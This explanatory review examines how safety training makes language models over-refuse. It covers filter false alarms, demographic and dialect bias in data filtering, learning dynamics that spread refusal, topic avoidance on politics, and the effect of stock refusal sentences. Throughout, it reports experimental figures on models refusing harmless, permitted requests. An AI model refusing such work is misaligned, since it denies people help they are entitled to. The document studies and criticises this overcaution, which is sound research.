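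Newer filters still make enough mistakes for this to matter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an F1 of 95.26% and a false alarm rate of 4.00% on XSTest, a benchmark with many pseudo-harmful prompts. At that rate, if 1% of requests were harmful and the filter caught every one, about one flag in five would be correct. The share of correct flags should be higher in practice, because ordinary requests are less confusing than the ones in XSTest.

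### What filters flag by mistake

Some developers accept low precision on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) preferred to remove too much text related to biological weapons rather than too little. They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. On a test set that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

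A classifier rechecked the flagged documents for a later stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. It still rejected others, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave.

These mistakes did little harm because O'Brien and colleagues deleted the documents, and a model can learn about basketball and oil prices from other pages. The average score on four general benchmarks was 56.05% without filtering and 55.53% with the word list alone. The same mistakes would have mattered more if each one had taught the model to refuse a question about basketball.

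The audit most relevant to refusal substitution tested a harm classifier from Maini and colleagues, who turned web pages graded 4 or 5 for harm into refusals. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran this classifier on another web corpus and had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, regrade a sample. Of 975 documents the classifier had graded 5, Opus gave 2.7% the same grade and rated 61% benign. Typical mistakes were domain registration records, safety data sheets, spam and source code. Opus also lowered the grade of 98% of the documents graded 4. Its grades may be wrong too, but the disagreement is very large.

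A wrongly flagged page doesn't always lead to a wrong refusal, because someone still has to invent the request being refused. Given a safety data sheet, a language model might write a question about poisoning a colleague, which should be refused, or one about storing bleach, which shouldn't. The audit doesn't measure how often each happens, because Minder and colleagues used the flags to decide where to insert short first-person comments about the text. They accepted many false alarms because the only consequence was a comment on a harmless page.

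They also tested a finished model from Maini and colleagues, which refused 33.2% of benign prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models. Much of the difference seems to come from fine-tuning rather than the filter's mistakes, because the rate fell to 17.3% when they applied their own fine-tuning to the pretrained version of that model.

### Which texts filters remove most

Filter mistakes affect some groups of people more than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) benchmarks seven filtering strategies on five samples of roughly 100,000 web pages each. The researchers identified the people named in the pages, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. The table gives their results for the five filters that look for harmful content. The first two are word lists and the others are classifiers.

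| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

Nearly every filter removed more mentions of women than of men. Part of the gap reflects the filters' purpose, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. Other matches are harder to defend, such as the phrase "married to", which was among the most frequent hits for HateBase, a list meant to find hate speech. The remaining two strategies, which select for quality, removed more men but left most of the toxic sentences in place.

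The choice of filter also affects what gets removed. Only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by FastText were also flagged by profanity-check, so two developers who both say they removed toxic text may have removed quite different sentences.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to more identities and newer filters. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, 30.1% of those mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. It flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions. Every sentence in the comparison had already been flagged by at least one of four other filters, which partly explains the high rates and means they don't describe ordinary text. The Central American figure might come from a batch of similar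 pages, since the analysis included regions with as few as 50 sentences.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the pretraining filters had flagged. One such sentence described how doctors examine a wart. The 88.5% isn't an error rate for the whole web either, because the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed.

Dialect also affects what filters remove. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The 16 included filters for language and quality as well as toxicity. In C4, a web corpus, a list of banned words cut the number of documents identified as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, compared with about 8% for the corpus as a whole. However,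 the method for identifying the dialect was rough. Native speakers found features of it in fewer than half of the texts they checked, and many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names.

One cause of such gaps is the data used to train the filters. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, early versions of Google's Perspective API rated comments as more toxic when they contained words like "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because its training data were biased.

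### How a gap in the data becomes a refusal

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmless questions about each of two groups of people, and a filter flags 3% of the questions about the first group and 1% of those about the second. Deleting the flagged examples leaves 970 answered questions about the first group and 990 about the second, a difference that would hardly affect the model. Replacing the flagged answers with refusals leaves the same answered questions but adds 30 refusals for the first group and 10 for the second. The group's name now helps predict a refusal, so training rewards the model for using it.

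Women account for about 21% of all the mentions that Stranisci and Hardmeier found, but roughly 44% of those FastText would remove. Deleting those mentions barely changes the corpus, since more than 99% of the mentions of women remain. But if a developer turned the removed passages into refusals, women would feature in them about twice as often as in the text as a whole.

A more accurate filter wouldn't necessarily close the gap. People write more abuse about some groups than others, so even a perfect filter will flag more of the text about those groups. Suppose someone asks what it means to be transgender and gets an abusive answer. The filter is right to flag it. Deleting the exchange or replacing the answer with a refusal would remove the abuse, but the refusal would also teach the model to treat the question as harmful.

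The unequal filtering is well documented, but the unequal refusals are a prediction from how training works, and no one appears to have tested it. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect on trained models to future work, and neither Deas and colleagues nor Stranisci and colleagues trained a model on the filtered text, with or without refusals in the gaps. A fairly simple test would be to train one model on data with the flagged examples deleted and another with refusals in their place, then ask both the same harmless questions, changing only the group or the dialect.

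### When wrong refusals may be worth it

A developer might accept all of this and still prefer substitution. If one harmful answer could help someone make a weapon, refusing a few hundred harmless chemistry questions seems justified. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar point about defences against deception. In its example, 0.1% of interactions are attacks, and the defence stops 90% of them while letting 99.9% of harmless interactions through. Its precision is still only 47.4%, so more than half of its interventions are mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how disruptive an intervention is and what harm it prevents. A call back before a large bank transfer may be worth many false alarms, while blocking routine calls may not be.

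The same reasoning gives a rough test for refusals. Let p be the share of substituted refusals that are correct, H the harm that a correct one prevents, and C the cost of a wrong one. Substitution is worth its price when

$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the example with 200 flagged requests, p is 0.6, so a correct refusal needs to prevent at least two-thirds as much harm as a wrong one causes. With the 14% precision calculated earlier, it needs to prevent more than six times as much. Refusing to give instructions for a dangerous pathogen would easily meet either threshold, but refusing a request because it involves swear words probably wouldn't meet the second.

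H should count only the harm that substitution prevents and deletion doesn't. If deleting the text already leaves the model unable to give the dangerous answer, replacing it with a refusal prevents little additional harm. C depends on what the user loses. Someone who can't get a joke written loses little, but a person asking about overdose symptoms may need the answer quickly. C is also higher if the model goes on to refuse harmless requests that the filter never flagged, or if most of the wrong refusals affect people who belong to one group or write in one dialect.

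Developers can also reduce the number of misplaced refusals. Only a small part of most datasets is flagged, so it is practical to recheck that part with a slower, more accurate model before writing any refusals. When O'Brien and colleagues added a second check to their word list throughout training, all the filtering together used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. To prevent misplaced refusals, the recheck would have to test whether the request deserves a refusal. If it tested only whether the text is harmful, refusals would still be attached to harmless questions that had harmful answers.

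## How refusal spreads to harmless requests and whole topics

Even when a model is trained to refuse a request it should refuse, the refusal can spread to other requests. Adjusting the model's weights so that it refuses to help a burglar also slightly changes its answers to questions about locks, filing cabinets and gardening. How much each answer changes depends on how similarly the model represents that question and the burglar's request, which may not match how similar they seem to a person.

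### What one training step does to another request

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out a formula for this effect. Let x be a harmful request in the training data, y the first token of its refusal, and x′ some other request. One small training step on x and y changes the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply to x′ by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

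Here π stands for the model's probabilities and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The other factors are easiest to understand from right to left.

G(x, y) is the gap between the model's current prediction for the harmful request and the refusal in the training data. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.1, the gap for that token is 0.1 − 1, or −0.9. As the model learns to refuse, the gap shrinks, and training on more refusals of the same request has less effect.

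K(x′, x), the kernel, measures how much the two requests depend on the same internal numbers. If z(x) is the list of raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, and θ stands for all its internal numbers, then

$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$$

Each ∇ term measures how sensitive the scores for one request are to each internal number. If a step on x mainly adjusts numbers that hardly affect x′, K is close to zero and the reply to x′ stays the same.

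A(x′) converts the changes in token scores into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. A token therefore becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than that average.

In a simplified case, a reply can start only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and a single number describes how similar two requests are. The table shows the size of the effects after one small training step on a harmful request that the model currently refuses 10% of the time.

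| Request | Similarity to the training request | Chance of "Sorry" before | Chance of "Sorry" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful request itself | 1 | 10% | 11.7% |
| A similar harmless request | 0.5 | 2% | 2.18% |
| A less similar harmless request | 0.1 | 2% | 2.04% |

The more similar harmless request changes about five times as much as the less similar one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis that derives the formula in detail, shows the same effect with handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 makes the model more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike, but hardly affects its prediction for a 0.

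Over many steps these changes add up. If the training set pairs requests x₁ to x_N with answers y₁ to y_N, one pass through it changes the reply to x′ by roughly

$$-\eta\, A(x') \sum_{i=1}^{N} K(x',x_i)\, G(x_i,y_i)$$

Refusals of similar harmful requests push the model toward refusing x′, while answers to similar harmless requests push it toward answering. The model can therefore learn to refuse a request even if its swap rate is zero. The push toward refusal is also stronger at first. In the simplified case, the gap on the harmful request is 0.9, but a harmless request that the model already answers 98% of the time has a gap of only 0.02. Ordinary examples therefore do little to counter refusal until it has begun to spread.

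The formula is an approximation for small steps. Using it to explain a whole training run also requires the similarities to stay fairly stable, which isn't guaranteed. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran experiments on 14 language tasks and found that a fixed kernel often describes fine-tuning when the task is framed as predicting a missing word.

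### Similarity measured inside the model

Researchers at Huawei applied the formula to over-refusal in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but the refusal rate for pseudo-harmful prompts, which only appear harmful, rose above 20%.

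The full kernel is too large to compute for a model with billions of internal numbers, so the researchers estimated a small part of it. They used only the most likely next tokens and some of the model's internal numbers, and only for the first token of the reply. They justified using only the first token with earlier work showing that it largely determines whether a model refuses. They divided the result by the similarity of x′ to itself to make different training runs comparable.

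They averaged these estimates over 25 harmful requests, 25 pseudo-harmful prompts and 25 ordinary requests. The similarity between the harmful and pseudo-harmful groups was particularly high and stayed fairly stable throughout fine-tuning, so training the model to refuse harmful requests evidently didn't make it represent the two groups less similarly.

The researchers also tracked the total probability that their smallest model gave to a list of typical refusal openings. Even for a question about how hurricanes form, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. That fits the formula, since refusals have the strongest effect at the start, before ordinary examples begin to counteract them. In the two larger models, the probability for the hurricane question changed only slightly.

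Pseudo-harmful prompts were more similar to ordinary requests than ordinary requests were to each other, which is harder to explain. By the same reasoning, answers to ordinary requests should make the model much less likely to refuse pseudo-harmful prompts. The researchers suggest that pretraining may have left imperfections in the model, but they don't explain how these would produce the pattern.

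They also tried to reduce the similarity directly, which is a stronger test of the account. Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a short stage before the fine-tuning on refusals. They took 250 pseudo-harmful prompts and 500 harmful requests, and trained the model to represent the two groups less similarly at one of its middle layers. This took less than a minute and substantially lowered the measured similarity. Fine-tuning then went ahead as before, with these results:

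| Model | Contrastive refinement | XSTest prompts answered | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 98% | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 66% | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 93% | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 79% | 59% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 93% | 85% | 91% |

The 250 pseudo-harmful prompts came from XSTest, so OR-Bench, another set of such prompts, is the fairer test. When the researchers instead added the XSTest prompts to ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 53% of OR-Bench prompts, and the other two models showed no improvement. However, contrastive refinement lowered the Llama model's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 45% to 39%.

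Reducing the similarity reduced the spread of refusal, which supports the view that similarity causes the spread. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also includes a proof that making the representations less alike must shrink the kernel, but the proof is invalid because its upper bound on the kernel's size can be negative, which is impossible for a size. The measured drop in similarity is therefore better evidence than the proof.

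The paper concludes that models learn this similarity during pretraining. The similarity was already high before the refusal training began, so that training can't have created it. But the researchers didn't vary the pretraining data or measure models partway through pretraining, so they haven't shown which part of pretraining is responsible. Plausibly, a model represents "how to kill a process" and "how to kill a person" similarly because it has learned from text in which similarly worded phrases usually have similar meanings.

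### What remains when the harm is removed

Most harmful requests also contain harmless material. Someone who asks how to steal documents from a filing cabinet mentions an office, a cabinet and some documents, and phrases the request much as anyone else would. Xue, Qi and colleagues tested whether a model learns to refuse requests that contain this harmless material, which they call a refusal trigger (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026).

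The researchers gave each harmful training request to GPT-4o and had it list the harmless events, then rewrite the request with only the harm removed. The filing cabinet request became one about accessing a cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then checked each rewrite by submitting it to GPT-4o, and tried again if the model didn't agree to help.

They also had GPT-4o write three further versions of each remainder. The first kept every person, thing and action but changed the wording. The second could drop one of these, and the third could drop any number. In the third version, the filing cabinet request was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

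The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused these requests. The last column is for training that also included ordinary harmless examples, with their loss weighted at 0.8 and the loss from the refusals at 0.2.

| Harmless test request | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original remainder | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
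| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only on refusals refused nearly everything in this test, so the rise from 3.6% to 100% is weak evidence about similarity. The last column is more informative. Rewording a request hardly changed the refusal rate as long as the content stayed the same, while removing content lowered it by about 26 percentage points. A second experiment, which used Llama 2 and placed refusals after a short compliant opening, gave a similar pattern, with refusal falling from 66.9% to 31.7%.

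This was close to a worst case, because Xue and colleagues built the test requests from the same harmful requests they had trained on. A user's question about filing cabinets would usually be less similar to the training data. To test more ordinary requests, they took harmless questions from a dialogue dataset called Koala and compared Llama 2's internal representations of them with those of the refusal triggers. The questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This fits the similarity account, although it is only a correlation.

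### Harmless examples that limit the spread

The sum above implies that answered requests resembling the harmful ones should protect best against over-refusal. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 generic harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset with 248 based on refusal triggers. In the table of results for Llama 3, the first five rows show how often the model refused harmless requests, and the last three show the attack success rate (ASR).

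| Test | Before training | Refusals and 22,000 generic examples | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K, database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| ASR on SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
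| ASR on JailbreakBench | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| ASR on HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The 248 matched examples reduced refusal far more than the generic ones did, but the model also complied with more harmful requests. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 8.0% with matched examples and 1.4% with generic ones. The difference was larger when Xue and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, with rates of 25.3% and 8.2%.

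Their paper says that matched examples brought refusal below its level before training, but its figures for supervised fine-tuning don't show this. Across the two models they trained this way, refusal rose in nine of ten comparisons and stayed at 0% in the tenth. Over half of the hard OR-Bench prompts still got a refusal.

Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and counted an attack as successful when no such phrase appeared. A useful answer that opened with an apology could therefore count as a refusal, and a harmless but evasive reply could count as a successful attack. Such errors probably don't explain the main result. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* compared a keyword search with two language models as judges, and the estimates for its conventionally fine-tuned model differed by at most nine percentage points. Most of the differences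 Xue and colleagues found are much larger.

The harmless examples helped only when they were very close to the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues used the second-level rewrites, which could drop one element, refusal on Koala was 54.6%. With the third-level rewrites it was 60.3%, slightly worse than with the generic examples.

Simple similarity between requests doesn't explain the mathematics result. A request about filing cabinets has little in common with a school mathematics problem, yet 248 such requests nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics, while 22,000 generic examples did not. Xue and colleagues point out that words like "inject" and "drop" are dangerous in some contexts and normal in database work, but that doesn't explain the refusals of mathematics. Another possible explanation, which no one has tested directly, is that the model trained with generic data learned to tell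 the two kinds of training example apart by style, answering requests that looked like Alpaca and refusing the rest. That shortcut doesn't work on matched examples, because the harmful and harmless requests look alike except for the harm.

### Training refusals on one topic

Measuring topic avoidance requires a different test, made up of harmless questions on a subject where the model has learned to refuse some requests. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026) ran such a test on politics. They wanted a model that would refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same events.

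Researchers generated about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and instructed the model, Qwen3-8B, to write refusals to them. Another model, WildGuard, checked that each reply was a refusal. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on these refusals alone. After four passes through the data, it refused 84.75% of new harmful political requests, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though the training data were about politics. But it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

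López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the improvement in safety from the rise in over-refusal. The model had no harmless examples to learn from, so training didn't penalize it for refusing widely. The experiment also had no comparison model trained to refuse requests on another subject, so it can't show whether politics contributed to the effect.

Their experiments with mixed data are more informative. The table shows the results after twelve passes. The rows use slightly different versions of the refusal data, so small differences between them may not mean much.

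| Training data | Harmful political requests refused | Factual political questions refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe answers on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | – | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and general requests answered by another model | 79.5% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| The same, plus factual political questions | 82.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
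| Refusals and general requests answered by Qwen3-8B itself | 76.0% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |

Adding general harmless requests to the training data cut XSTest refusals from 70% to 13%, or to 3% when Qwen3-8B itself wrote the answers. But the rate of unsafe answers rose back to between 18% and 21%, so most of the apparent safety improvement on other subjects had come from the model refusing almost everything.

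The last row is clear evidence of topic avoidance. This model refused only 3% of harmless XSTest prompts, almost as few as before training, but 31% of factual political questions. López-Ávila and colleagues largely prevented such political refusals by adding about 5,000 answered factual political questions, which cut the refusal rate from 53.0% to 4.6% in the third and fourth rows. The addition left XSTest refusals unchanged, so the two kinds of over-refusal needed different data to correct.

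The same addition worked on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Refusal of factual political questions fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest refusals barely changed. A simpler comparison left out the general requests and measured Qwen3-8B after four passes. Adding factual political questions cut their refusal rate from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also lowered refusal of closely matched harmful requests from 91.9% to 87.7%.

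López-Ávila and colleagues also wrote nearly 12,000 harmless prompts containing dangerous-sounding words, such as "shoot" used about games. These reduced XSTest refusals too, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they raised or lowered the rate of unsafe answers.

The table has no figure for factual political questions before training. But the original model refused only 9.5% of harmful political requests, so it presumably refused few factual ones. Some of the test questions may also be faulty. One published example asks about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened, and a reply that pointed this out might have counted as a refusal. Such flaws could affect the exact rates, but they wouldn't explain why adding factual questions to the training data reduced refusals so much.

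### Wording, meaning and topic

Refusal can spread to harmless requests that share alarming words with harmful ones, to harmless requests with similar content, or to a whole subject. The experiments support all three, though not equally well.

The most evidence is for refusal spreading to harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained models on 20,000 ordinary examples and up to 2,000 harmful requests, most of them paired with refusals. The model trained on all 2,000 harmful requests gave overly cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so it hadn't simply become worse at answering. But XSTest also includes prompts about sensitive subjects, such as discrimination, so alarming words may not account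 for every refusal.

Grammatical form also affects whether a model refuses. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" were more likely to comply when asked to write a guide to breaking into a house. Training a model to refuse a harmful request can therefore make it refuse harmless prompts that use similar words, without making it refuse a harmful prompt that has the same purpose.

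The evidence that refusal spreads by meaning comes mainly from the refusal triggers. Refusal stayed almost the same when the wording changed but fell when the content changed. However, the reworded requests kept many of the same nouns, such as "office" and "documents", so the experiment doesn't fully separate meaning from wording. A stricter test would use paraphrases that share no important words with the original requests.

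Topic avoidance is well demonstrated for politics in two models, but the evidence for other subjects is weaker. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a search for topics that Tulu-3, an open model, had learned to refuse. Simple prompts such as "What do you think of [topic]?" were enough to produce refusals on explicitly sensitive subjects like fraud. Asking what someone thinks of fraud is harmless, so the refusals look like topic avoidance, but the search was meant to find the topics, not to measure how often the model refuses harmless questions about them.

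Refusal is also hard to confine to one subject when a model is altered without fine-tuning. *Refusal Steering* (2025) adjusts a model's internal activity while it is running. This raised refusal of political prompts to as much as 72% with only a modest effect on other prompts, but pushing the rate toward 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports on edits to a model's weights, each meant to increase refusal of one category of harm. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the edit for health raised refusal of harmful health requests from 10% to 50%, but the edit for crime raised the same rate to 60%. This suggests that the edits strengthened a general tendency to refuse, though it isn't evidence of over-refusal, because all of these requests were harmful.

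One reason may be that models organise refusals partly by the grounds for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines directions, patterns of internal activity that make a model refuse when researchers strengthen them. In Gemma-2-9B, another Google model, the directions mainly corresponded to the reason given for the refusal rather than the subject of the request. No one has shown that fine-tuning a model to refuse works the same way, but if it does, a refusal could spread between unrelated subjects when similar reasons for refusing seem to apply.

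### The same harmless requests after deletion

A deleted example has no term in the sum, so it can't push similar harmless requests toward refusal. If the model answered questions about filing cabinets before fine-tuning, it should still answer them afterward.

Bianchi and colleagues trained one model on ordinary examples alone. On XSTest, they often preferred its replies to those of the models trained on safety examples, because those models tended to refuse. But it also gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked.

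Deleting flagged examples from a fine-tuning set also doesn't correct refusals the model learned earlier. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, Llama 2, which already had safety training, refused 22.2% of the harmless remainders before any new training. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers might reduce that rate.

A filter's mistakes widen the difference between deletion and substitution. The harmless requests that a filter wrongly flags are often the ones most like harmful requests, and good answers to them would best limit the spread of refusal. Both treatments lose those answers, but substitution also adds refusals where harmless and harmful requests are hardest to tell apart. A developer using substitution could partly compensate by writing a harmless version of each flagged request and including a proper answer to it.

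## What a fixed refusal sentence teaches

An assistant might reply "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" because the user is planning a burglary, because its employer has banned the whole subject of break-ins, or because it distrusts this particular user. The wording is the same in each case, so a model trained on it can infer the reason only from other training examples or from what it learned in pretraining.

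### Five explanations for one refusal

The explanations differ in which harmless requests they would lead a model to refuse. The table lists five explanations and, for each wrong one, the kind of training example that would count against it.

| Explanation of the refusal | Harmless requests it would also rule out | Training example that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| This request is harmful | None | – |
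| This topic is forbidden | Which front-door locks do insurers prefer? | An answered question about locks |
| This user is suspect | Whatever the same person asks next | An answered follow-up in the same conversation |
| I cannot do this | Practical tasks of a similar kind | An answer to an equally difficult task |
| I should protect myself | Anything that might bring blame, such as a question about a medicine's dose | A careful answer to a risky but legitimate question |

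"I can't" literally means "I am unable to", and models sometimes give inability as their reason for refusing. When Kim and Kim asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, a model trained on refusals with a stock opening apologised, explained that as an AI it had no physical abilities, and referred the user to a plumber. That excuse has nothing to do with harm, though this is a single reply and the model may have picked up the excuse from other chatbots' replies in its pretraining data.

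Bayes' rule shows which examples could separate the first two explanations. Call them the harm rule and the topic rule. Each training example changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{harm rule} \mid \text{example})}{P(\text{topic rule} \mid \text{example})} = \frac{P(\text{harm rule})}{P(\text{topic rule})} \times \frac{P(\text{example} \mid \text{harm rule})}{P(\text{example} \mid \text{topic rule})}$$

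Suppose the two rules start with even odds, and an assistant following either one would refuse 98% of harmful requests about break-ins. Each refusal then multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.98, which is 1, so the odds are still even after 300 refusals.

Adding one answered question about which locks resist burglars favors the harm rule. If an assistant following the harm rule would answer 95% of such questions and one following the topic rule would answer 5%, this example moves the odds from even to 19 to 1, a 95% probability for the harm rule. A second answered question raises the probability to 99.7%. If the filter mistakenly puts a refusal after a harmless question about locks, that example divides the odds by 19, canceling the effect of one answered question.

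The numbers are only an illustration, since a language model doesn't keep a list of rules and update their odds. But the point about refusals holds however the model learns. Two models that both refuse every harmful request in the data have the same loss on those examples, even if one of them would also refuse to discuss locks. This fits the political experiments by López-Ávila and colleagues, in which training on answered factual questions largely kept models from avoiding the topic.

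Adding answered harmless requests doesn't always help, though. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, researchers penalized harmful answers instead of training models on refusals. They then added 3,335 answered prompts that look harmful but aren't to data containing 1,000 harmful requests. This made the smallest model, Llama 7B, less safe, and when the researchers raised the penalty to compensate, it sometimes replied in languages other than English. The data contained no good replies to harmful requests, which may be why the two kinds of example worked against each other.

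### How a minority refusal can win

Fixed wording also matters when the model generates a reply, because the model puts all the probability of a stock refusal on one opening but spreads the probability of a useful answer across many.

Suppose a model has learned to refuse a harmless question 30% of the time. The table shows an invented distribution for the first word of its reply. The last column shows the probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, a common kind of setting that favours likely words. This setting squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one.

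| First word | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 30% | 49% |
| To | 20% | 22% |
| The | 15% | 12% |
| You | 12% | 8% |
| There | 10% | 5% |
| Here | 8% | 3% |
| Five other words, 1% each | 5% | Under 1% |

If the system samples from the original probabilities, it refuses 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it refuses about half the time. Under greedy decoding, where the system always picks the most likely word, it refuses every time, even though the model assigns 70% of the probability to useful answers.

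More generally, let e be the probability of the refusal and m the share of useful answers that begin with the most common opening. "Sorry" is the likeliest first word when e is greater than (1 − e)m, which means

$$e > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

In the example, m is 20/70, or 0.29, so the refusal wins once its probability passes 22%. If useful answers were varied enough to lower m to 0.1, the refusal would win above 9%.

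Varying the first word of the refusals would weaken this effect. If the same 30% were spread evenly over 15 different first words, each would get 2% and greedy decoding would choose "To". Using "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "I won't" would not spread the probability in this way, because all three begin with "I".

### Removing the apology and keeping the reason

Kim and Kim tested the effect of the stock sentence by changing the responses in a safety dataset but not the requests. They started from four pretrained models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, so earlier safety training couldn't affect the results. The ordinary examples came from Alpaca, and the 256 harmful requests with safe responses came from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset.

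A larger model first put all the safe responses into one format, a short refusal followed by at least two sentences of rationale. It then made versions with only the refusal, with only the rationale, and with the refusal moved to the middle or the end. The rationale was either request-specific, naming what the user asked for ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), or generic, referring only to "this kind of behavior".

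The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. OKTest, like XSTest, contains pseudo-harmful prompts, so higher is better on both. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Safe responses in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Refusal only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
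| Refusal in the middle of the rationale | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Refusal at the end | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Generic rationale only | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Request-specific rationale only | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Removing the refusal sentence raised compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 0.39 to 0.71, and naming the problem in the request raised it to 0.80. Removing the sentence also raised compliance in the other three models, from 0.49 to 0.75 for Mistral-7B, from 0.44 to 0.68 for Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.37 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B.

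Removing the refusal sentence sometimes made the models less safe, but only slightly. On MaliciousInstruct, harmful compliance rose from 0.02 to 0.06 for Llama and from 0.00 to 0.06 for Mistral. When GPT-5.1 judged the same replies, removing the sentence changed harmful compliance by at most 0.03 and did not always raise it. On four harder benchmarks, which include requests written to get around safety training, the model trained on rationales alone did about as well as the one trained on refusals with rationales. Llama and Mistral did worst on these benchmarks when trained on the stock refusal alone, with average harmful compliance of 0.25 and 0.27, compared with 0.20 and 0.15 when trained on rationales alone.

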